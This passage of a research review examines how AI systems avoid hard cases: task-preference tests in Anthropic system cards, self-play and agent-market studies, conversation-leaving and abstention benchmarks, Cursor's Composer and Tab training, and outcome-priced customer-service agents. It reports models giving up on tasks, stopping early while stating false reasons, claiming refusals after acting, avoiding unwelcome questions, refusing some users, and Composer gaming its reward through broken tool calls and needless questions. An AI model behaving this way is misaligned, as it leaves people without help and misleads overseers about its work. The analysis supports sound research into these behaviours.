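The risk is probably greater for open-ended tasks such as writing. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that setters without an outside check tend to favor familiar tasks, and may swing between trivial and overly difficult ones because they get no feedback on how well the solver is doing. Developers are extending the approach to longer tasks where outside checks exist. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the setter proposes tasks with many steps and gets no reward for invalid ones. As the solver improves, the reward increasingly favors longer sequences.

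### Agents that settled into predictable surroundings

An agent can also change its surroundings by how it acts during a task. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Finishing a task earned 10 points. Because agents rarely finished one early in training, Wang added a small bonus when an agent predicted what it would see next more accurately than it had the time before, and a matching deduction when it predicted less accurately. The agents ended up in states where they predicted almost everything correctly and completed almost no tasks. The title refers to a philosophical puzzle about why an agent built to minimize surprise wouldn't stay in a dark room.

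The bonus could total at most 1% of the reward for finishing over a whole attempt, but normalising rewards within each group of attempts made it much more influential. Suppose four attempts all fail, with bonuses of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. After normalisation they score about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Dividing every bonus by ten would give exactly the same scores.

Wang tested bonuses of three sizes, the largest ten times the smallest, and the agents collapsed with all of them. When Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as those without a bonus. The bonus directly rewarded predictability, and predictable surroundings aren't necessarily easy. But the bonus has the most influence when every attempt fails, so it is most likely to draw an agent away from tasks it finds hard.

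### Choosing jobs in a simulated market

Language models can also choose tasks by reasoning about what pays, without any further training. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated freelance market called AI-Work to study this. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids on up to five jobs, naming a price for each, or skips the bidding to train one of its skills. It has a hidden skill level and a public reputation for each type of job. In the standard version, the market ranks bids mainly by

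reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4

so a good record and a low price both help. Agents can see recent results and a ranking by earnings, but not their rivals' bids.

Each completed job has a quality score y between 0 and 1, which updates two running totals, r for good work and s for bad:

r ← λr + y

s ← λs + (1 − y)

reputation = (r + W × a) / (r + s + W)

The factor λ makes older jobs count for less. The value a is the average recent quality across the market for that type of job, and W is its weight, so newcomers start at the average.

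With λ = 0.85, W = 1, a = 0.6, r = 3 and s = 1, an agent's reputation is 0.72. A job done at quality 0.9 raises it to 0.75, and one done at 0.3 lowers it to 0.64. Leaving the job to someone else keeps it at 0.72. The formula doesn't adjust for the difficulty of jobs, so an agent that could recognize difficult ones would protect its reputation by not bidding on them.

Chiu and colleagues compared a flat fee, which pays an agent its full price regardless of quality, with performance-linked pay, which multiplies that price by the quality score. Performance-linked pay raised the average benefit to clients from 0.31 to 0.66 on the researchers' scale, and it helped in every version of the market they tried. Agents also trained more on average, but this effect was weaker and depended on how the reputation system worked.

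If jobs varied in difficulty, performance-linked pay could also discourage agents from taking hard ones. If pay were proportional to quality, an agent would earn $9 from a $10 job it did at quality 0.9, but only $3 from one it did at 0.3. The hard job would have to be priced at $30 to earn the agent as much as the easy one. With a flat fee, the agent would earn $10 from either job, and only its reputation would give it a reason to avoid the hard one.

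Because one AI agent can do many jobs at once, the researchers also measured how concentrated the market becomes. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when agents share the work equally and close to 1 when a single agent gets nearly all of it. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could build separate reputations in different niches. The agents in this test acted at random, so the result reflects the market's rules, not decisions by language models.

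In another test, language models did shift their bids toward better-paid work. The researchers swapped the budgets partway through, so that a poorly paid type of job became well paid. Agents prompted to think about their own skills, rivals and long-term plans shifted their bidding toward it by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for agents with a more standard prompt.

AI-Work barely models hard cases, so it can't show whether such agents would avoid them. In the main experiments, the quality of an agent's work on a job equals its skill at that type of work, with random variation of about 5%. Jobs of the same type have different budgets but the same difficulty. An agent that avoids work it is bad at is specializing, which helps clients if a more skilled agent takes over. To measure avoidance, researchers would need to include harder jobs within each type and let agents recognize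 them. They could then check whether those jobs get fewer bids when the results count toward reputation.

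## Tests of which tasks and users finished models choose

Another way to test for hard-case avoidance is to offer a finished model two tasks and see whether it tends to take the easier one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published tests like this since 2025, and academic researchers have run them on models from many developers. An early test found a slight preference for easy work, but newer Claude models mostly prefer difficult tasks, up to a point. Models also avoid certain questions and users, usually for reasons other than difficulty.

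### Easy tasks and difficult ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document published with the models to describe how they were tested, includes a test of which tasks Opus 4 chooses. The researchers generated easy, medium and hard tasks that also varied in topic, type and likely effect on the world. They showed Opus 4 two tasks at a time and told it to complete whichever it preferred. After 75 rounds, they converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by whom they beat. Some options let the model opt out, such as "Do nothing", and the researchers used the average rating of these options as a baseline. The model would generally rather do nothing than a task rated below that baseline.

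Opus 4 had only "a weak preference for easier tasks", and whether a task was harmful mattered far more. It rated 87.2% of harmful tasks below the baseline of doing nothing, compared with 7.9% of beneficial ones. So the preference for easier tasks affected which task Opus 4 took first, but seldom led it to prefer doing nothing over a beneficial task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use, describes a larger test with 3,600 tasks, most based on real requests. Another model rated the tasks' difficulty from 0 (looking up a one-word answer) to 10 (research-level work). This time the models tended to prefer the more difficult tasks. The correlation between preference and difficulty appeared to increase with capability and was highest for Mythos Preview. However, difficulty also correlated with novelty (0.76) and complexity (0.83).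 Mythos Preview liked inventing new languages, but much less so when the researchers reduced the task to writing a simple vocabulary list. Anthropic therefore interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, tests the effect of difficulty separately from the rest of the request. The researchers wrote families of tasks in which only one property changes. For example, every task in a family might request a proof for the same student with the same deadline, but with theorems ranging from simple to research-level. They then measured how often each model chose each task over tasks from a fixed reference set. For every model, this rate rose with difficulty and then fell.

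Mythos 5 had the strongest preference for difficult tasks, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview. This ranking uses the slope, which is the average change in win rate for each step up in difficulty. Mythos 5's preference decreased on the most difficult tasks, but the slope can be positive even when the win rate falls at the highest level. For example, if a model's win rates at four levels of difficulty were 40%, 50%, 60% and 55%, the slope would be 5 percentage points per level.

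The fall at the top matters most for hard-case avoidance, but it is difficult to interpret because how hard a case is depends on the model as well as the task. A proof that is routine for Mythos 5 may be hopeless for a small model. Researchers would have to compare each model's choices with its success rate on the same tasks to find out whether models avoid tasks at the point where they start to fail. Even if they do, a model that chooses the task it can finish could be making the right decision, provided somebody else takes the other one.

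In one version of the Mythos Preview test, the researchers told the model that other agents would complete the leftover tasks. Its ranking of tasks stayed fairly similar across this and most other wordings, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. The exception was a version that asked for the most helpful task, which produced a ranking that correlated at only 0.48 with the usual one. In one example, Mythos Preview chose to design an art installation about how an animal senses the world instead of a low-cost water filter, even though it described the filter as more useful. A model that chooses its own work could therefore neglect people who need help even if it doesn't avoid difficult tasks.

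It isn't clear how much the models' behavior has changed since Opus 4, because Anthropic also changed the test. The stronger correlation in more capable models suggests that at least some of the change is real. A task that was hard for Opus 4 may also just be easier for its successors.

### Giving up partway

A model can also choose a difficult task and then abandon it. Several people who used Mythos Preview inside Anthropic reported that it gave up on tasks, saying they were too difficult and that it didn't want to continue. It kept refusing even after several exchanges with the user. Anthropic's automated monitoring missed these cases, but the company received enough reports to think they might not be isolated incidents. This is the closest example in the system cards to a model declining a hard case because it is hard. The reports don't show whether the model could have finished the tasks.

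Mythos 5's internal activity suggests that the model sometimes stopped early without giving the real reason. Anthropic examined this activity with a tool that translates it into short English descriptions. In one case, a user asked the model to search a knowledge base exhaustively. It ran one search, reported that there were no relevant papers and stopped. The descriptions mentioned a token budget running out, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. In another case, it ended a long session of speeding up code, and the descriptions mentioned tiredness and a growing risk of introducing bugs. The tool can produce false descriptions, and its output doesn't prove that the model was acting on these thoughts.

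The abandoned search could also be mistaken for a finished one. A user who reads that no relevant papers exist may well believe it and not complain, and a company that measures success by counting complaints would then record the search as a success.

### Tedious work

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers and required each to start the task it chose. The longest tasks came from a collection of professional work, and the researchers cut these off after 300 tokens without telling the models in advance. They use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and they take no position on whether models have feelings.

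In one experiment, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same job, such as alphabetizing 40 or 80 words. Three jobs were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Models were generally more likely to choose the short version of a tedious job than of a creative one, even when both jobs required the same amount of text. This gap tended to be larger in more capable models, though the trend was uncertain among the nine that didn't reason before answering.

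Tedium is different from difficulty. Converting 68°F to 20°C is easy, and the eightieth conversion on a list is no harder than the first, while a difficult proof may not be tedious. If an agent avoided tedious work, its success rate on attempted cases would probably fall, because it would be turning away cases it nearly always gets right. Avoiding hard cases raises that success rate.

Long lists can be both tedious and hard to complete without error. If a model gets each conversion right 99.9% of the time, it has a 92% chance of completing 80 items without a mistake and an 85% chance of completing 160. A metaphor has no single right answer, so lengthening a list of metaphors adds less risk. Some apparent tedium aversion could therefore be error avoidance. The experiment can't rule this out because it matched the tasks by length, not by the chance of a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, though, a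 model would be likely to complete either conversion list without a mistake, so neither is a hard case.

### Unwelcome answers and distressed askers

Wang and colleagues also had the models choose which of two questions to answer. The questions were mostly real ones from the website Quora, and the researchers had the models label them on 15 features. They then estimated how much each feature affected a model's choices when the others stayed the same. Converting their Elo figures into percentages gives a better sense of the size of these effects:

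| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen over a similar question without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer could help a lot | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

The third row is the most relevant to hard-case avoidance. Suppose someone asks whether their novel, which 40 publishers have rejected, is about to become a bestseller. The honest answer is easy to work out, but the user will probably dislike it, so the question is easy for a model scored on accuracy and hard for one scored on user ratings. A model scored on ratings can avoid the bad rating without lying by choosing another question.

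Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy". They suggest that training on human ratings once taught models to flatter users, and that models now avoid questions that would require disappointing someone. This is plausible, and the behavior would resemble that of the model in an earlier experiment that talked simulated users out of trips it couldn't book. But the researchers couldn't test the explanation because they had no versions of the models from before this training.

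Two other results are evidence against avoidance. Models preferred questions where a good answer could help a lot. A surgeon worried about a report card, by contrast, might turn down the patients who would gain the most. Models also preferred questions from people who sounded distressed, who may be among the harder users to satisfy. But the distress labels are less reliable than most. The models' agreement on the emotional tone of questions was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

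A model that picks a question only 14% of the time when it has a choice might still answer it every time if it came alone. So these preferences would leave people without help mainly when an agent chooses from a list too long for it to finish, such as a shared inbox.

### Refusals that depend on the user

A more direct way to test whether models avoid certain users is to keep the question fixed and change only the description of who is asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara put short biographies before factual questions, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was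 no biography. It declined some questions about nuclear power, anatomy and history from less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions correctly for other users.

The questions were the same, so the model could have answered these users, and difficulty can't explain why it didn't. This doesn't look like an attempt to protect a success rate, because a correct answer would have been a success whoever had asked. Safety training that taught the model to treat some users as suspicious is at least as likely an explanation.

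Those three models are now very old. Wang and colleagues found that newer models lean in a similar direction, but only mildly. The models preferred well-written questions, had a smaller preference for askers who seemed sophisticated, and slightly avoided questions tied to a particular culture or region. This is weaker evidence about refusals, because the models always answered one question in each pair. The wording of the questions also changed with the apparent user, so the models may have been choosing clearer questions rather than better-educated people.

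Developers usually report refusals as an average. Anthropic, for example, says Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rarely refuse harmless requests on sensitive topics. An average can hide a large difference between groups. If a tenth of users were refused 11% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time, the overall rate would be 2%.

### Leaving the conversation

A user whose request is refused can try again, but a model that can end the conversation can avoid the user altogether. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) studied when models do this. It gave models three ways to leave: a tool that ends the conversation, a phrase with the same effect, and a question after each turn asking whether the model wanted to leave.

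The researchers then replayed real conversations between people and earlier OpenAI models, and had three small or medium-sized open models respond at each point. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. After two corrections, the researchers estimated that models would leave 0.06% to 7% of conversations in real use. The first correction was needed because the models left up to four times as often when they were continuing another model's conversation, for reasons the researchers couldn't fully explain. The second was for false positives, which made up about 22% of departures when the researchers asked a model directly whether it wanted to leave.

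To find out why the models left conversations, the researchers examined 8,319 that one of them, Qwen2.5 7B, had left. Many involved sexual content, harmful requests or abuse. Others involved role-play, which the model may have associated with attempts to get around its safety rules. In others, users insisted on playing the assistant.

A less common pattern looks more like hard-case avoidance. In some conversations, the user correctly pointed out a mistake, and Qwen recognized it, lost confidence in its ability to give accurate information, and left. The user still needs the right answer. Leaving might be reasonable if the model couldn't provide one, but it would be better to admit this and suggest another source. Ensign and colleagues don't say how common these cases were, so the overall rates of leaving shouldn't be read as rates of hard-case avoidance.

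The researchers estimated that in up to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method, a model would leave without having refused anything. Prompts designed to defeat a model's safety rules made refusals less common but tended to make leaving more common. A company that measured only refusals would therefore miss some of the users its model turned away.

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations, partly in case the model has interests that matter. According to Ensign and colleagues, the model is instructed to use the tool only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect the user, and never with someone who may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. These limits keep the model from abandoning some of the people who most need a response, whatever it would prefer.

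### Acting when it would be better to stop

In tests, agents more often carry on when they should stop than decline when they should continue, which is the opposite of what one might expect if models had learned to protect their success rates by declining. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of almost identical tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent has everything it needs for one task in each pair, while in the other the researchers changed a single detail so that the agent should refuse or ask a question. For example, an agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but in the changed version the official register gives the year as 2025.

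An agent that always acts gets every first task right and every second task wrong, and an agent that always refuses does the reverse. The results were:

| | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Both tasks in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

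Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. Skill at abstaining was almost unrelated to skill at acting. A given model was, if anything, slightly less likely to get the second task in a pair right if it got the first one right.

The average gap of 21 points somewhat overstates how eager the agents were to act. An agent passes the second task only if it explains that it isn't going ahead or asks for clarification. In about 18% of these runs, it held back from the harmful action but didn't say so. Counting those runs as abstentions would raise the abstention rate to around 78%, close to the rate for acting. Silent halts are still a problem, because the user gets neither the work nor a reason to look for help elsewhere. In another 2.6% of runs, the agent took the harmful action and then claimed to have refused, as when it cancels a flight before finding out that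 it can't rebook.

These results make it unlikely that current agents are generally overcautious. They are weaker evidence about hard cases, because the reason to abstain was always a flaw such as missing information, contradictory instructions or a broken tool, rather than a low chance of success on a legitimate request. All 17 models succeeded on the same 36% of the tasks on which they should act, so many of those tasks weren't hard. An agent that attempts flawed requests could still turn down difficult ones.

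### Dispositions and their causes

All of these tests measure a model after its training is complete. By then it has learned from human writing, people's ratings of its answers and automatic checks on its work, and any of these could have caused a given preference. A model might avoid alphabetizing 160 words, for example, because people write that such work is boring. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found were probably unintended, since developers want their models to do tedious work and often reward them for it. But outcome reward can also produce unintended preferences.

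The attraction to difficulty is just as ambiguous. It could be evidence against a harmful effect of outcome reward, or it could itself come from training on problems with checkable answers. In group-normalised training, models learn most from problems of intermediate difficulty, so it would not be surprising if their preference rose with difficulty and then fell. No experiment has linked this kind of training to such a preference.

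Researchers could see when a preference appeared by giving the same pairs of tasks to snapshots of a model from different stages of training. Anthropic has already interviewed four snapshots of Mythos 5 about its values and circumstances, one from before the later stages of training and three from during them. To find what caused a preference, researchers would also need to train copies of a model that differ only in their reward, as they did in the experiments on abstention.

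A cheaper test would use a finished model and change only whether the result counts, as the survey of New York's surgeons did by asking about two equally risky operations. Researchers could offer an agent the same difficult task twice, once with and once without a notice that its success rate will determine which jobs it gets next. Models may well respond to such a notice. Anthropic examined a related version of Mythos 5 during training on coding tasks and found internal activity that often suggested the model expected to be graded, and sometimes that it was adjusting its work to please the grader.

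The existing choice tests don't penalize a model for picking a difficult proof and getting it wrong. Its choices are therefore more like a surgeon saying which operations are most interesting than a surgeon deciding which patients to operate on when the state is about to publish death rates.

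## Products trained or paid on user outcomes

Some companies train commercial AI products on users' reactions or charge for them by results, so failure can lower a model's training score or the company's revenue. The clearest case is Cursor's coding agent Composer, which learned two ways of avoiding bad scores during training on live users. Vendors of customer-service agents also have revenue that depends on how each conversation ends, but their published terms and announcements don't show that the models have learned to avoid hard cases.

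### How Composer learns from live users

Cursor's coding model, Composer, reads and edits a programmer's files, searches the code and runs commands. Cursor trains it first on simulated coding sessions, then on real ones. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that each live training cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results haven't dropped noticeably. Users typically react within an hour of a suggested edit, so this outcome reward arrives much sooner than a learner's exam result.

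Training on live requests makes it harder to adjust for difficulty, because the model gets only one attempt at each request. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the AI infrastructure company Fireworks, who worked on the model, contrasts this with simulated tasks, which a model can try 16 or 128 times. Cursor hasn't said whether it adjusts live results for difficulty in some other way. Federico Cassano, its research lead on the model, declined to describe the reward in the same interview.

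### Broken tool calls

In the first behavior, Composer made broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, while Cursor was still discarding examples with broken calls.

The model never trained on the discarded examples, so training probably taught this indirectly. Suppose that on some difficult kind of task, the model makes a valid call 98% of the time and a broken one 2% of the time. The valid attempts mostly end badly, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so broken calls become more common even though nothing rewards them. On easy tasks, the valid attempts mostly end well, so training makes them more likely and broken calls less likely. The model therefore ends up making broken calls mainly on hard tasks. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer did this deliberately, but this process can produce the same behavior without any foresight by the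 model.

Cursor's fix was to count broken calls as failures. If a success earns 1 and both a failed attempt and a broken call cost L, an honest attempt with success chance p beats a broken call by

p − (1 − p)L − (−L) = p(1 + L)

This is positive whenever p is above zero, so even a 5% chance of success is worth trying for.

The fix may be weaker in long sessions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which describes a later version, explains that one failed tool call among hundreds barely changes the reward for the whole session. Cursor therefore added feedback at the point of the error. It inserts a short hint, such as a list of available tools, which changes the model's probabilities for that step, and then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. This seems aimed at ordinary mistakes, and Cursor doesn't connect it with the earlier avoidance.

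### Questions in place of risky edits

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't count every question as a failure, because asking is often right. For example, if an app has two login pages and the user asks for a change to "the login page", a question can prevent a wrong edit.

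Suppose an agent scores 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user undoes, and 0 for a question. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected score of −0.2, so the agent scores better by asking a question. If the user's reply raises that chance to 80%, the question has helped the user. If the request was already clear, the reply changes nothing and the question only wastes time, but it still scores 0 rather than the edit's expected −0.2.

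Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in the real reward function, "the incentive never reverses", and that editing would have dropped steeply if they had left it alone. They don't explain the quirk. One would expect the drop to level off once the risky edits were gone, because the remaining edits should mostly earn positive rewards. Perhaps even ordinary edits lost points on average, or reluctance to edit may have spread from risky edits to safe ones, as reluctance spread from hard questions to easy ones in Che and colleagues' experiments.

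Cursor caught this by monitoring and then changed the reward function to stabilize the behavior. Its researchers published a chart of Composer's edit percentage over time, but not the old or new reward formula. They also haven't said how they noticed the broken calls, how common either behavior became, or how many of the questions were unnecessary.

They argue that such tricks are less likely to work for a model trained on real users than for one trained in simulation, because people trying to get work done reject results that would pass a benchmark. The argument is fair for tricks that users can punish, but in this case the users' displeasure did not affect the reward, so someone at the company had to find the problem another way.

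In the company's live comparison, training a version called Composer 1.5 on users' reactions raised edits that persisted in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. If the first figure is the share of edits that survive, a model could raise it by skipping risky edits. The fall in dissatisfied messages makes it less likely that skipping explains the whole improvement, but the researchers don't define the first measure or say whether the comparison came before the fixes.

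Composer is still the best evidence that a commercial system can learn hard-case avoidance from its reward. The developers saw the behavior appear during training, could inspect the reward that caused it, and had little reason to invent a fault in their own product. How much the behavior harmed users is unknown.

### Other escape routes in Composer's training

Cursor made several choices in simulated training that affect whether a model can avoid a bad score. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor kept sessions that ran past the length limit after small trials showed no benefit from leaving them out. Cursor also penalized poor use of tools, such as creating a to-do list and abandoning it, and gave the model more of the harder tasks late in training.

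A penalty for effort could also teach an agent to give up on hard tasks, which may take hundreds of steps. Composer 2's penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, but so do the 21 units between 99 and 120. A long task still costs more in total, but each additional step costs less, so an agent that is already deep into a hard problem has less to gain by stopping.

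Cursor also watched for unexpected behaviors and added rewards to correct them. At one point the model started using only the terminal, and at another it wrote long chains of reasoning into code comments. A separate test checks for "eager editing", which means changing code when the user only asked a question. A model that had stopped editing would probably do well on that test, so it can't show whether the model edits when it should. Cursor's main benchmark helps check that, because its tasks call for a median of 181 changed lines.

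### When the developer wants the model to decline

Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, also learned to decline, but this time the company intended it. Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, in total more than 400 million times a day. Often the model can't predict the next edit from what is on the screen. A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, who could have carried on typing if Tab had shown nothing.

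In their 2025 post on Tab, Jackson and colleagues start from the threshold they want and choose a reward to match. With their simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, a suggestion with a chance p of being accepted is worth

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by showing it only when p is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

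The new model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new model would make 790 and users would accept about 303, while rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. This assumes both published figures are relative changes, as the wording suggests. (If the 28% meant percentage points, accepted suggestions would rise by about half in this example.) If the suggestions are equally useful, programmers get about as much help as before with far fewer interruptions.

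### Easier suggestions

That assumption can fail. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, examined using the chance of acceptance to choose between suggestions. They suspected this would favor short fragments. If each line of a seven-line suggestion independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole suggestion has only a 48% chance. The first line alone would score much higher, even though it saves the programmer less work.

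To test this, they trained a model to predict which suggestions programmers would accept, using records from 535 users of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. They then took correct solutions to 164 Python problems and cut each one off at every possible point, making candidates that ranged from the first token to the full answer. When the prompt included at least one line of the solution, the top-ranked candidate in more than 60 problems was no longer than a fifth of the remaining code. In at least 40 problems it was a single token. When the prompt contained only a description of the problem, the top-ranked candidates did not tend to be short.

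This is a small-scale version of hard-case avoidance, in which the system picks the easy part of a task instead of an easy task. The evidence is limited because the researchers ranked prepared answers and didn't train a coding model on the reward. The prediction model was also trained only on suggestions that Copilot had selected to show, which may already have been short.

The same researchers studied when to hide suggestions. With their more aggressive setting, the system would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions in their test data, and users would have rejected 91.3% of those. Users accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions, and the system would have hidden about 46 of those 225. The acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to about 38%, but programmers would have lost a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted, a loss of coverage that Tab's figures don't show.

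Mozannar and colleagues also derive a threshold from programmers' time. A suggestion isn't worth showing if its chance of acceptance is below

(time to check it + time spent waiting) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it)

If a short suggestion takes 5 seconds to check and saves 10 seconds of writing, it is worth showing only if the user is more than 50% likely to accept it. If a long one takes 15 seconds to check and saves two minutes, the threshold is 12.5%. With a single threshold of 25%, Tab would show some short suggestions that waste time and hide some long ones that would save it. This is a good reason for Tab's real reward to take size into account, though Cursor hasn't published how.

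### Customer-service agents sold by the resolution

Several companies now sell customer-service agents for a fee per resolved conversation. One is Intercom, whose agent Fin costs $0.99 per "outcome". Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, sets out which conversations Intercom bills for. Zendesk introduced its current tiers in May 2026, and HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* gives that company's rules as of August. Salesforce, which has agreed to buy Fin, began offering this kind of pricing in July. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes a looser arrangement. Their main terms are:

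| | What counts as resolved | What the vendor earns from a handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | The customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help | Usually nothing, but $0.99 if the client set up that handoff as part of a procedure |
| Zendesk | The customer doesn't follow up for 72 hours, and a language model judges that the request was resolved | Nothing |
| HubSpot | The agent shares a source or performs an action, and the visitor doesn't trigger a handoff within 72 hours | Nothing if the visitor triggers it in time; other handoffs don't cancel the charge |
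| Salesforce | The agent resolves the issue without a request for a human or negative feedback | Nothing if the customer asks for a human |
| Sierra | Whatever Sierra and the client agreed beforehand | Nothing in most cases |

These terms mostly give vendors a reason to keep hard cases. A vendor earns nothing from an immediate handoff or from a failed attempt that ends with the customer asking for a human, so it loses only the cost of trying. Suppose Fin has a 30% chance of solving a problem and the customer has another 20% chance of giving up and leaving. Trying then earns the vendor about $0.50 on average, while an ordinary handoff earns nothing. If a human would have solved the problem, the customer would have been better off with the handoff.

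Two fifths of that $0.50 comes from customers who gave up. Sher confirms that Intercom charges when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates. A conversation also counts as resolved if the customer asks for a person but goes quiet when Fin, on the client's instructions, asks for more information before the handoff. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. For clients who use Fin with another company's helpdesk software, Intercom's *Fin pricing* counts 24 hours of silence as a resolution.

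The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* argues that a shopper's silence doesn't show whether they were satisfied or went to a competitor. It makes the same objection to automated checks of the conversation. Zendesk's check should still catch some failures, such as an answer that obviously missed the question, and Zendesk doesn't deduct those conversations from the client's allowance. But a language model that reads only the conversation will probably miss a confident answer that the customer later discovers is wrong.

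Fin's terms also discourage the tactic that Composer learned. When a customer doesn't reply, Intercom earns $0.99 if Fin gave an answer but nothing if it asked a clarifying question. A vendor paid this way has some reason to prefer an agent that guesses over one that asks for clarification.

Vendors could still gain by avoiding cases that are expensive to attempt. If a long technical problem costs $0.40 in computing and the fee is $0.99, attempting it is profitable only when the chance of earning the fee is above about 40%. The terms don't disclose these costs, so it isn't clear how often this matters. A higher fee for harder problems would weaken the incentive to avoid them. Sierra acknowledges that some issues would normally require a 20-minute call with technical support, and it negotiates with each client what counts as an outcome. For work that is mainly routing customers elsewhere,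 it suggests charging per conversation, whatever the result.

### Which conversations enter the count

The client often decides which cases the agent sees. HubSpot lets companies filter conversations by criteria such as issue type or customer tier. Suppose a company gets 800 routine requests, of which the agent resolves 80%, and 200 complicated ones, of which it resolves 20%. If the agent receives everything, it resolves 680 of 1,000, or 68%. If the company sends the complicated requests straight to its staff, the agent resolves 640 of 800, or 80%. A vendor paid per resolution earns less when the complicated requests are left out, so it wants them included, but a vendor that advertises its resolution rate has a reason to exclude them.

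The company's decision may be sensible, since its staff might solve most of the complicated requests. The decision also doesn't reflect anything the agent learned. But anyone comparing two vendors' resolution rates would need to know which requests each agent received.

### A vendor's incentive and a model's behavior

Pricing shows what a company gains from, but it doesn't affect a model's behavior unless the developer builds a similar incentive into training. Intercom may have done so with Fin, whose model it trained with reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes, according to VentureBeat. If those outcomes include customers who left without replying, training could reinforce behavior that tends to precede silence, including answers that discourage people from asking again. The published descriptions don't specify whether the training reward uses the same definition of a resolution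 as billing does.

Intercom's results are inconclusive. *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that one large gaming company's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75% when it switched to the new model. A different mix of customers is unlikely to explain such a sudden rise, but the rise could include people who gave up. For the next version, Intercom reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions, which is better evidence because the customer has to respond. Even so, a reply such as "Ok thanks" counts as confirmation, and polite goodbyes were a misleading training signal for the shopping agent in Kongsilp's experiment.

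According to The Pricing Conundrum, HubSpot switched in April 2026 from charging $1 per conversation its agent handled to $0.50 per conversation it resolved. Comparing the agent's behavior before and after the change could be useful. If it became less likely to hand customers over to human staff, the new incentive might have affected how HubSpot designed or trained it. To show that the model itself had learned the behavior, researchers would have to give the old and new models the same conversations, with the same instructions and handoff rules.

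### Medical images that a system rejects

An AI system can also turn away hard cases because of a fixed rule. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, rejected images below a set quality standard. Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied its use in Thai clinics, where poor lighting often spoiled the images (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months. Patients could then have to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease.

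The system gained nothing by rejecting an image, and its threshold for rejection didn't change in response to results from the clinics. Its rejection rate therefore depended on the photographs, so better lighting should reduce it. Composer's editing rate, by contrast, changed because training altered the model.

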